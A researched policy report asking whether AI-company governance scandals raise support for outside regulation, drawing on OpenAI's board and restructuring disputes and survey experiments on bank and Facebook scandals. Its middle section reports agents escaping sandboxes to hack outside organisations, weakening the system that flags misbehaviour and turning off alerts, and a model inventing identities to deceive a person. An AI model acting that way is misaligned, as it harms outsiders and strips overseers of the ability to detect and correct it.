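# Do governance scandals at AI companies increase support for outside safety regulation?

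## What is a governance scandal at an AI company, and what could it change?

A governance scandal at an artificial intelligence (AI) company is a publicised failure of the company's own oversight that draws wide disapproval. The failure may involve the board of directors, a safety policy, how managers treat staff who raise concerns, or delays in telling the public that something has gone wrong. The best-known case began on 17 November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, put pressure on the board, and within days Altman had his job back and most of the directors who had removed him had left.

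People who watch an AI company's own checks fail might conclude that the state should impose checks from outside. They might instead blame that particular company and take their work or their subscriptions to a rival, which would change who builds and sells the technology but not the rules.

### Scandals, failures and accidents

*In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) draws on earlier research to define a scandal as a breach of a law or norm that becomes public and that the media cover intensively and disapprovingly. A company that quietly understaffs its safety team has failed at governance, but there is no scandal until someone reveals it, and perhaps not even then if other news dominates that week.

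The effects of scandals are hard to study because the cases people remember are the ones that reached an angry public. Taeku Lee, a political scientist at Harvard, conceded in an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, that the average effect across all scandals might be neither very big nor very positive.

In a technical accident, an AI system does something harmful that its makers did not intend. A governance failure is a failure of people's decisions and of the bodies that should have checked them. No software malfunctioned at OpenAI in November 2023, for example. One event can involve both kinds of failure. Several lawsuits claim that ChatGPT encouraged users, including teenagers, to kill themselves, as the legal scholar Teodora Groza recounts in Verfassungsblog's *Musk v. Altman* (2026). If the claims hold, the model's output was a technical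 failure. The allegation that OpenAI released its models too quickly and without adequate safety testing concerns governance. The company's engineers may well be the right people to fix a technical failure, but a governance failure raises doubt about leaving the fix to the company at all.

Pepper Culpepper, Lee's co-author at Oxford, says in *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (Kempf, 2026) that a scandal "is an act of corporate malfeasance". A fall in AI share prices would not qualify by itself, even if many savers lost money. He acknowledges that the distinction is not always clear. In the 2008 financial crisis, the public blamed a whole industry, even where individual offences were hard to identify.

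### Why AI companies claimed to govern themselves

Internal governance means the rules and bodies a company uses to check itself, such as its board, safety policies and channels for staff concerns. Outside regulation means legal duties that a public body enforces, such as audits, incident reports or licences. A voluntary commitment falls between the two, as a public promise that no law obliges the company to keep.

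Several leading AI companies have offered their internal governance as a reason to trust them with a risky technology. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Donations could not cover the cost of its research, so in 2019 the charity added a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a profit capped at 100 times their investment. The charity kept control. The profit cap has since been removed, and according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, in October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company that must advance a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders.

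Anthropic, a rival developer, is also a public benefit corporation. It added a trust of five people with no financial stake in the company, who choose a growing share of the board and eventually a majority, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. Companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they will test a new model for and what they will do if they find them.

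All of these arrangements are supposed to let someone inside the company block a profitable decision. Altman cited this kind of check before the 2023 crisis. Asked whether the world should trust him, he said it shouldn't trust any one person and added, "The board can fire me. I think that's important," Fast Company Middle East reported.

People disagree about how much the promise is worth. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes the 2025 structure as the "strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of the restructuring, thinks the outcome goes against OpenAI's charitable mission but is much better than the original plan, because the non-profit can still stop a model's release. At Anthropic, a large enough majority of stockholders can amend the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent, according to the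 Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

Former OpenAI directors Toner and McCauley (2024) write in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They are hardly neutral, having lost a fight over the point, but they had also seen how the company was governed from the inside. Groza goes further and wants the law to regulate internal governance, through compulsory safety boards with independent experts, or observers whom a regulator places inside the company. Such duties would count as outside regulation, because a company could not drop them when they became expensive.

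### Focusing events, broad and narrow

Some scandals act as focusing events, which are sudden, uncommon events that draw public and official attention to a policy problem. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 and used it loosely to cover a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, and even a policymaker's personal experience.

In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and set much stricter tests. The event must be sudden and relatively uncommon. It must do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, the harm must fall on a particular place or community of interest, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event at the same time. Culpepper and his co-authors relax the last two conditions. They point out that Goldman Sachs knew the market was falling well before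 the public did, yet nobody would deny that the 2008 crisis focused attention on banks.

Altman's dismissal meets most of Birkland's tests. It was sudden and rare, and it surprised even Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, complained that "surprises are bad" (Fortune, 2023). It fits the harm test less well, because it injured nobody, and whether it revealed a future danger depends on what one thinks the board was for. A late disclosure can also meet the tests, provided that the hidden event hurt an identifiable group and that officials did not learn of it before the public did.

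Silenced staff and dropped safety promises fit Birkland's definition badly, because they tend to build up over months and the harm is mostly predicted. They can still count as symbols under Kingdon's definition. One restrictive contract, or one sentence missing from a revised policy, can come to represent a suspicion that many people already held. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019), a conference draft, recounts that Kingdon thought symbols worked this way, but Birkland would drop them from the definition.

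Neither definition makes it possible to predict which events will have consequences. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) stresses that nobody can know beforehand how strongly an event will focus attention. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings repeatedly attract attention but seldom change the law, because the issue is bitterly contested and each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. *During Disaster* also cites research that single events rarely open the way to new policy, while accumulated experience sometimes does. If that holds for AI, a series of moderate scandals could matter more than one spectacular scandal.

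### Five things a scandal might change

People who talk about a "backlash" against AI companies tend to conflate several outcomes. One is policy preference, the policy a person wants. Culpepper and colleagues measure it partly by asking whether people agree that the government should increase its regulation of companies such as Amazon, Facebook and Google. Another is issue salience, how important a person finds an issue, whatever policy they prefer. The same researchers measure this by asking how important regulating technology companies is "to you personally".

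A scandal can also make trust in a company collapse without changing anyone's view of what the law should be. It can affect what staff and customers do, including resignations, job applications and cancelled accounts. It can also lead to a change in the law, even if opponents of that change don't alter their views. Culpepper recalls that Republican senators stopped blocking the Dodd-Frank financial reform in 2010, after embarrassing hearings about Goldman Sachs, although they disliked the bill as much as ever.

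Preference, or whether voters favour a rule, is easy to confuse with salience, or how much they care about it. The difference matters to politicians because a legislator gains little by antagonising an industry over a rule that most voters favour but hardly care about. Researchers disagree about whether salience changes much. Some find that what people regard as personally important stays stable for years because it is tied to their identity. Others find that salience responds to the news, though they have mostly asked people what matters to the country.

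A scandal can increase support for regulation without making the issue more important to people personally. In 2015 journalists revealed that scientists at the oil company Exxon had forecast global warming accurately in the late 1970s, but that the company went on to emphasize the uncertainty of the science in its lobbying. Culpepper and Lee later had Americans read about this. Doing so increased support for climate regulation among Democrats but not Republicans, and neither group came to see the issue as more important to them personally.

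### Four rival hypotheses

The *demand hypothesis* holds that scandals strengthen support for outside regulation. Technology policy is what political scientists call a hard issue, because it is complicated, most people have no firm view on it, and the parties have not yet taken clear positions. On this view, a scandal gives people new information, someone to blame and a reason to be angry.

The cleanest test is an experiment in which researchers randomly assign people to read about either a scandal or something neutral, then ask both groups how strongly they support outside safety regulation. The average difference between the groups' answers, called the treatment effect, measures only how coverage can affect people who have just read it. Outside the experiment, the best evidence is a tracking poll, which repeats the same question over time, showing a rise in support that starts soon after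 the scandal and lasts. The hypothesis that scandals increase support is weaker if the experimental groups do not differ, or if the rise in the polls began months before the scandal or fades within weeks.

A law passed after a scandal is weaker evidence of the scandal's effect than it looks, because the bill may have come first. The European Union's privacy regulation was already before the European Parliament in 2013, when Edward Snowden disclosed how much data technology companies had shared with American and British intelligence. Culpepper credits the leak with making the regulation tough, but the leak did not prompt the bill.

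Under the *redistribution hypothesis*, scandals mainly move staff and customers from one AI company to another, while priorities stay the same. Whether this happens depends largely on whom people blame. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Americans of both parties overwhelmingly agreed that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was guilty of fraud. Culpepper and Lee found that people who got their news mainly from right-leaning media blamed the collapse on moral failure at the top, while people who relied on left-leaning media blamed a failure of regulation. Someone who blames a bad boss has no particular reason to want a new law and may look for a better boss instead. Rival companies can encourage people to blame the individual by presenting the offender as an exception in the industry.

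The redistribution hypothesis would be supported if departures from the accused company jumped and arrivals at its competitors rose to match, while support for regulation stayed flat and neither the old employer nor the new one changed how it tests and releases models. Evidence against it would be that the people who left quit the industry or began campaigning for legislation, or that the company reformed its practices to keep its staff, because priorities would then have changed.

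A scandal could do both. An engineer can resign, join a competitor and sign a letter asking for legislation in the same month. The *joint hypothesis* predicts that movement between companies and demand for regulation rise after the same event. It is most convincing if the people who switch companies are also the ones who become more supportive of regulation. But switching might instead replace political action. If customers who changed company after a scandal cared less about regulation than similar customers who stayed, the redistribution hypothesis would be the better description.

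The *settled-opinion hypothesis* is that scandals do neither, because people had already made up their minds. In its favor, Lawfare reports that 80 percent of US adults believe the government should regulate AI safety even if that slows progress, which leaves little room for support to rise (a ceiling effect). The hypothesis would be stronger if polls showed that support was high before the first scandal and stayed flat through the later ones. Those polls would have to cover people who had heard of the scandals, since flat support might otherwise only mean that nobody noticed. Supporting the hypothesis would also take evidence about staff, such as resignation rates that hold steady because the employees who minded had already left.

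A rise in support from an already high base would count against the idea that opinion is settled, and so would a change in how strongly people hold their view. When Kempf asked Culpepper whether scandals change opinion or activate opinion that already exists, Culpepper was "tempted to say yes and yes". He said the views are largely there beforehand, and the scandal brings them together and focuses attention on them. If he is right, people could have settled preferences about regulation while the importance they attach to it still changes. Settled opinion can also include a good deal of lukewarm agreement. In the four-country study by Culpepper and colleagues, respondents in every country leaned towards regulating technology companies before anyone had read about a scandal. Yet only 36 percent of the centrists and conservatives who would later read the scandal article supported regulation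 strongly.

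## Which failures at AI companies became public, and what did each reveal?

Until the summer of 2026, the best-known governance scandals at AI companies were disputes about who controlled OpenAI and what its staff were free to say. Since July 2026, attention has shifted to AI systems that got into other organisations' computers without permission, and to how long their makers took to notice and tell anyone.

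### The board that dismissed Altman

In November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit wanted to remove Sam Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. In the statement announcing his dismissal, they accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no example, so staff and investors had to guess what they meant.

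Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. By 20 November, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors brought him back and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. The directors had the legal power to dismiss a chief executive, but sticking to their decision could have left the company with almost no employees. When Altman returned, D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep his seat.

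The letter is weak evidence of what the staff thought about safety. Many of them hoped to sell some of their shares in a planned deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis had put that deal in doubt.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full report. The lawyers concluded that the dismissal came from a loss of trust rather than worries about product safety or the company's finances. They thought the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required it to dismiss him. Altman rejoined the board when OpenAI published the summary.

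People still disagree about why the directors lost trust in Altman. Verfassungsblog attributes the dismissal to concerns about both integrity and safety. Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Sutskever later testified that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. If Toner is right, the lawyers' distinction between trust and safety is less clear than it sounds, because directors can't supervise safety work if they can't trust what they're told about it.

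### A safety team closes and the exit agreements come out

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led the team. Both resigned in mid-May 2024. Within days, OpenAI closed the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

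Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI described closing the team as a way to spread safety work across the company. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the fifth of computing power it was promised. OpenAI disbanded another alignment team in February 2026, according to Verfassungsblog. That month, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

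In the same week as the 2024 resignations, Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign exit agreements promising never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some were most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety, refused to sign and expected to lose his shares.

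Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares and that the company had never taken any back. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to do so and bore Altman's signature. The signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, and how much he knew is still unclear. Within about a week, OpenAI had dropped the clause and told most former employees that it would not enforce their agreements to stay silent.

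Outsiders saw few former employees criticise OpenAI before May 2024, but this is weak evidence that few had complaints. The agreements gave former employees a strong financial reason to keep quiet and barred them from mentioning that reason.

### The restructuring and *Musk v. Altman*

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it planned to free its business from the charity's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who both approved the revised version later that year. The charity, now called a foundation, keeps the right to appoint the company's directors. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Bonta gave his approval under a binding agreement, which required an internal committee to review the safety and security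 of each model. Part of OpenAI's internal governance is therefore now a legal obligation to California.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival developer, xAI, wanted a court to undo the whole reorganisation and remove both Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and accused the two men of turning to moneymaking behind his back. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, reports that he also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $180 billion.

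The trial in Oakland, California, lasted about three weeks and ended on 18 May 2026. Nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued after the three-year legal deadline (Fortune, 2026). They did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original non-profit structure. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it that day. Fortune reported that she called the evidence for the verdict substantial and said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

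OpenAI won Musk's suit, but the jurors did not decide whether it had broken its founding promise. They also left open whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, and whether Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a competitor, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, and Bloomberg Law described the dispute as heading to appeal with its core claims untested.

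The case also didn't test OpenAI's safety practices, as the judge said during the trial. People interested in how the company governs itself can learn more from the litigation than from the verdict, because the litigation put testimony such as Sutskever's on the public record. WilmerHale's full report is still private.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking many steps on its own, such as visiting websites and running code. Developers test agents in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off other people's computers. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that between 8 and 13 July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The article drew on investigations by OpenAI and by METR, a non-profit that evaluates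 AI systems.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and suspected an AI agent acting on its own. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its system was responsible and called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Associated Press, *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*, 2026). The agents' behaviour was a technical failure, but OpenAI's failure to notice it may have been a governance failure. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face contacted it days later.

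OpenAI has conceded that early warning signs in the weeks before the break-in could have prompted it to respond sooner. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026, the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. He also alleges that it broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. If he can prove the last two claims, the Hugging Face case would show that OpenAI broke its own commitments as well as missing warning signs.

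Much of the disagreement is over whether the attack was foreseeable. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said it felt "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI has called it a "warning shot" for the world and promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention. Bonta calls it the predictable result of a culture that puts growth before safety, and points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings make it harder for the company to claim that it had no reason to watch its test environment closely, though they were too general to show that it expected this attack.

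OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded to the suit mainly by saying that the state appeared to "single out" the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since July. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

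### What OpenAI knew before it told anyone

OpenAI spoke publicly about the Hugging Face incident soon after learning of it, but was slow to do so with several others. The dates show that those delays had different causes.

On 24 May 2026, OpenAI's agents began posting on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, and they eventually made more than 15,000 edits. A moderator noticed the edits in June and started deleting them. On 21 June, someone using addresses on OpenAI's own network visited the site, and the editing stopped the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI said nothing publicly about the wiki until 5 September, the day after a group of outside researchers published a report on it.

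The network addresses are circumstantial evidence that somebody at OpenAI knew of the problem by late June. They don't show who it was or whether senior managers heard about it. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities tied to OpenAI. If the visitors were staff investigating the edits, OpenAI had seen its agents misusing an outside website about two and a half weeks before the Hugging Face attack began.

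OpenAI said it had treated the episode as research. It classed the agents' behaviour as misalignment, meaning that a model acts in ways its makers did not intend, and said it had traditionally written about misalignment in technical publications. It considered the wiki episode "similar to the ones we'd shared" already, according to its statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Engadget also relays a Reuters account that OpenAI had known for weeks and kept quiet while it dealt with criticism over Hugging Face.

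Both explanations could be true. But a technical publication about a kind of behaviour is little use to a wiki moderator who needs to know whose agents are on the site and how to make them stop. OpenAI more or less accepted this when it said that its disclosure practices had to expand. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides what to report.

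The Australian case was more serious because it affected a government. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a public-facing portal that holds statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident on 24 September, after a phone call with Altman, and complained that the company had taken too long. The government said the portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and that the agent had not reached any personal information.

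For part of those twelve weeks OpenAI did not know, and for the rest, at least ten days, it knew while the Australian government did not. The first delay raises doubts about the company's monitoring, and the second about its willingness to disclose what it knows. Under Birkland's strict definition, the case would not count as a focusing event, because officials heard of it two weeks before the public did.

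On 25 September OpenAI said that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, though it had found no evidence of a compromise. The same day Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. Three days later it reported failed attempts to hack Canada's national archives on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce said it could not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, and OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

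In October OpenAI published four more incidents from June, two of which it classed as critical. In one, a model spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. In another, a model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had at first blocked it. OpenAI discovered three of the four only in August or September, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian article that draws on Fortune. By October the company's reporting page listed 19 incidents. Most had happened in May or June, months before OpenAI identified or published them.

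On 20 October OpenAI disclosed that, during two internal coding tasks, its agents had weakened the system meant to alert staff when models misbehave and had turned off some of its alerts. The company listed no outside party as affected and said it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation" (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). This failure may still matter more for internal governance than the wiki did, because managers rely on monitoring to know when to apply a safety policy.

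There is also evidence that OpenAI's internal checks can sometimes delay a profitable release. On 28 September, the company postponed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Pusateri was right that other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had hacked into three organisations during security tests. It found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 past test runs. It said it had contacted the organisations but did not name them.

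On 5 August, it became public that one of Meta's models had broken into another company and changed that company's internal systems. Meta hasn't named the company or explained what the model changed. The Associated Press lists the case as a disclosure by Meta, but Tom's Guide makes clear that Meta was confirming a report by The Information, a technology news site.

Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies about four months earlier, in May. It did so after The Wall Street Journal asked about the hacks.

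All three developers blamed test environments that were wrongly set up and left connected to the internet. The same contractor, a security start-up called Irregular, ran the tests at Meta and Google, and its spokesperson said the Meta episode involved the same kind of problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. Tom's Guide points out that OpenAI's agents worked their way around restrictions, whereas the other three companies described human mistakes in configuring a test. This difference weakens OpenAI's defence. A wrongly configured test is still a governance failure, since the developers chose the contractor and were responsible for checking its work, but it is easier to understand and fix.

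Some of Anthropic's later disclosures don't fit that explanation. On 9 October it reported that one of its models, while making up and performing practice tasks on random web pages, had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police never received it. On 23 October Anthropic said that its model Mythos 5 had invented identities to pressure a real person into accepting malware during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model was very hard to divert once it had begun the attack, even after being told that real people were involved.

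### Who found out, and how much is still unknown

Outsiders were often the first to disclose a failure. Hugging Face detected its own intruder, independent researchers documented the wiki, journalists prompted Google and Meta to speak, and a prime minister announced the Medicare case. The main exceptions are Anthropic's July review and OpenAI's later incident reports. Outsiders can find the traces an agent leaves when it changes someone else's website, but if agents switch off a company's internal alerts, the public learns of it only if the company publishes it. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent failures that outsiders could see and failures at companies that report a lot. A company with few scandals may have good controls or may just disclose less.

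The published totals are hard to compare. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta publicly described these as "80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that they were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI also says it has notified more than 100 organisations, a number that is higher partly because one incident can affect several organisations. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, many of which may prove harmless.

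Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give his office detailed information about all the incidents it knows of, and of answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts and other public material. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Until a court or inquiry sees the underlying records, the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of how large the problem is.

In the table below, harm includes unauthorised entry, changes to systems and unwanted clean-up work, even where nobody has shown a financial loss. By that definition, the scandals of 2023 and 2024 harmed hardly anyone outside OpenAI, while most of the 2026 agent cases affected an identifiable outsider. The most serious alleged harms are in the separate lawsuits over ChatGPT and suicide. At least eight states have now brought such suits, which mainly concern a product on sale rather than agents in testing.

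| Case | When it happened, and when it became public | Type of failure | Harm to anyone outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Altman's dismissal and return | November 2023; public at once | Board control | None shown |
| OpenAI: closure of the superalignment team | May 2024; public within days | Dropped commitment, if the team never received its computing power | None shown |
| OpenAI: exit agreements | Public in May 2024, after Vox's report | Suppression of criticism | Former staff risked losing their shares; OpenAI says it never took any |
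| OpenAI: restructuring | Completed in October 2025; argued in public throughout | Board control and dropped commitment, both disputed | Musk alleged a betrayal of donors; the jury did not decide |
| Anthropic: pause pledge | February 2026; public at once | Dropped commitment | None shown |
| Google: three companies hacked | May 2026; public in September | Late disclosure | Yes, three companies |
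| OpenAI: German wiki | May and June 2026; public in September | Late disclosure | Yes, moderators had to clean up |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | June 2026; public in September | Late disclosure, after late detection | Unauthorised access, but no personal data |
| OpenAI: four further June incidents | June 2026; public in October | Late disclosure, mostly after late detection | Yes, including the wallet's owner |
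| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 2026; public the same month | Missed warnings; California also alleges broken commitments | Yes, Hugging Face |
| Anthropic: three organisations hacked | Public in July 2026, after an internal review | Late detection | Yes, three organisations |
| Meta: another company hacked | Public in August 2026, after a press report | Incomplete disclosure | Yes, one company |
| Anthropic: false police tip | July 2026; public in October | Late disclosure | None shown; the site marked it as spam |
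| Anthropic: pressure on a software maintainer | Summer 2026; public in October | Late disclosure | Yes, the model deceived a real person |
| OpenAI: disabled alerts | Public in October 2026 | Failure of internal monitoring | None listed |

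## Do corporate scandals make people want more regulation?

Political scientists have run experiments on scandals at banks, at Facebook and at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. On average, people who read about a scandal were somewhat more in favour of regulation than people who read a neutral business story, although views barely changed in some countries and among some groups of voters. None of these experiments involved a scandal at an AI company, and a search for experiments that did found nothing. Whether the results apply to AI depends a good deal on why people changed their minds and on how many people don't already support regulating AI.

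### Bank scandals in six countries

Culpepper, Jung and Lee ran the largest study, reported in *Banklash*, in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. In early 2020, they surveyed 27,673 people about their politics and their views on banks. About 17,500 of those people then took part in the experiment, between February and May. About 11,100 read an article about a bank scandal, and a control group of about 2,100 read about an ordinary company outside banking, such as the retailer Office Depot. The rest read other articles about banks.

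Each scandal was real and involved a well-known bank, such as Wells Fargo in the United States or Deutsche Bank in Germany. The researchers wrote five versions for each country. The plainest described the scandal without mentioning politics. Two others added comments from either a left-wing or a right-wing party. The "victim" version told the story of one person the bank had hurt. The "capture" version attributed the scandal to close ties between banks and government, including people moving between senior jobs in the two.

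Afterwards, everyone rated six statements about financial regulation. One was that bank executives should go to jail if they take excessive risks that endanger jobs and the economy, and another was that there should be no limit on bankers' bonuses. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more support for regulation.

All five versions raised support, by between 0.10 and 0.13 points. An increase of 0.1 is equivalent to one reader in ten moving up a full point and the rest not moving. The effects were 13 to 17 percent of a standard deviation (the usual spread in people's answers), smaller than the researchers had planned for, since their earlier unpublished work pointed to about a third. An upbeat article about a bank and its chief executive had no significant effect.

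Scandals clearly increased support for regulation in Australia, France, Germany and the United States. The effect was also positive in Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but too small to distinguish from zero. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance, so the result doesn't show that scandals have no effect on British or Swiss voters.

It is unclear which of the five versions of the story was most persuasive. The version with comments from a right-wing party had the highest average effect, at 0.13, but the differences between versions could easily be due to chance. The capture version had the most consistent effect across countries, including a clear effect in the United Kingdom, so it is plausibly the most persuasive.

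The researchers tested the capture version again between August and October 2020 using different banks, such as Goldman Sachs instead of Wells Fargo in the United States. The average effect fell to 0.06. It was about 0.10 in Australia, France and the United Kingdom, and not significant in Switzerland, Germany and the United States. Australia's result in this second round disappeared in some of the researchers' checks. Switzerland was the only country where the capture version had no clear effect in either round, while British readers responded to it both times.

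Culpepper and colleagues attribute the German result to the particular article they used and the American one to the heated election season. They may be right, but scandals at AI companies will also break during election seasons. They suspect that Swiss readers had less hostility toward big banks for a scandal to bring out. When asked how much they trusted big banks, Swiss respondents most often chose the midpoint of the scale, while the most common answer in every other country was the lowest score.

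The researchers chose banking partly because voters know little about it. In every country surveyed, at least 40 percent of respondents said they understood the main issues in finance "slightly well" at best. Two of the researchers later studied technology for the same reason.

### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained private information on as many as 87 million Facebook users through an app on the site. It could use the information to aim political messages at particular voters. In March 2023, Culpepper and colleagues tested how reading about this affected people's views in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and they published the results in 2026.

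The researchers surveyed the same people twice, about ten days apart. In total, 3,986 people completed both rounds, roughly 1,000 in each country. The first survey measured their existing views. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned each person to read either about the scandal or about the everyday business of a retailer. They adapted the scandal article from real press coverage in each country.

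To measure support for regulation, they tried out ten statements in nine pilot surveys and kept four. Besides the general call for more regulation of companies such as Amazon and Google, the final list covered:

- stopping technology companies from profiting from people's private information;
- preventing them from spreading false or harmful content, even if that limits free expression;
- regulating them more even if it means fewer inventions like the iPhone.

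People rated each statement from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The last two statements mention a downside of regulation, so agreeing with them takes more conviction than agreeing that regulation is a good thing. But the scale has no item about safety tests, incident reports or licences, so someone could score 5 without having an opinion on whether an AI developer should have to report an escaped agent.

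Support rose in all four countries, most in the United States (0.32 points) and least in the United Kingdom (0.10). The researchers had expected no effect in the United States, where all the big technology companies have their headquarters. Support rose about as much among people on the right as among people on the left.

The personal importance people placed on technology regulation rose more than their support for it did. The average effect on importance was 0.44 points, and it reached 0.55 in the United States and France.

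Culpepper and colleagues also report that the share of centrists and conservatives in the scandal group who strongly supported regulation rose from 36 to 50 percent after they read about the scandal. Among progressives, the share rose from 53 to 63 percent. The researchers conclude that the coverage created majority support across the political spectrum.

These figures show how views changed among people who read the scandal article, but some of that change may have other causes. During the ten days, people may have seen other news or thought more about the questions they had already answered. The treatment effect is the change among these readers minus the change in the control group, who read about the retailer. For example, if strong support among centrists and conservatives in the control group had risen from 36 to 40 percent, the scandal article would account for 10 of the 14 points.

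The figure also makes small changes in opinion look large. The researchers counted people as strong supporters if their average rating was above 4, so someone who rated every statement 4 in the first survey and then raised one rating to 5 became a strong supporter. The effects of 0.10 to 0.32 points are the better guide because they come from comparing the two randomly assigned groups.

### Does anger do the work?

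Reading about Cambridge Analytica raised people's anger by 1.58 points, about five times the largest effect on support for regulation. Culpepper and colleagues argue that people who read about wrongdoing become angry, and that this anger makes them want the government to put it right.

Their calculation has two steps. The article raised anger by 1.576 points. Among people who had read the same article, each additional point of anger went with 0.144 points more support for regulation. Multiplying the two gives

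1.576 × 0.144 ≈ 0.23

so the route through anger is worth about 0.23 points of support, which falls between the British and American effects. The researchers calculate that anger accounts for more than 99 percent of the article's effect on support, on salience and on people's intention to take political action.

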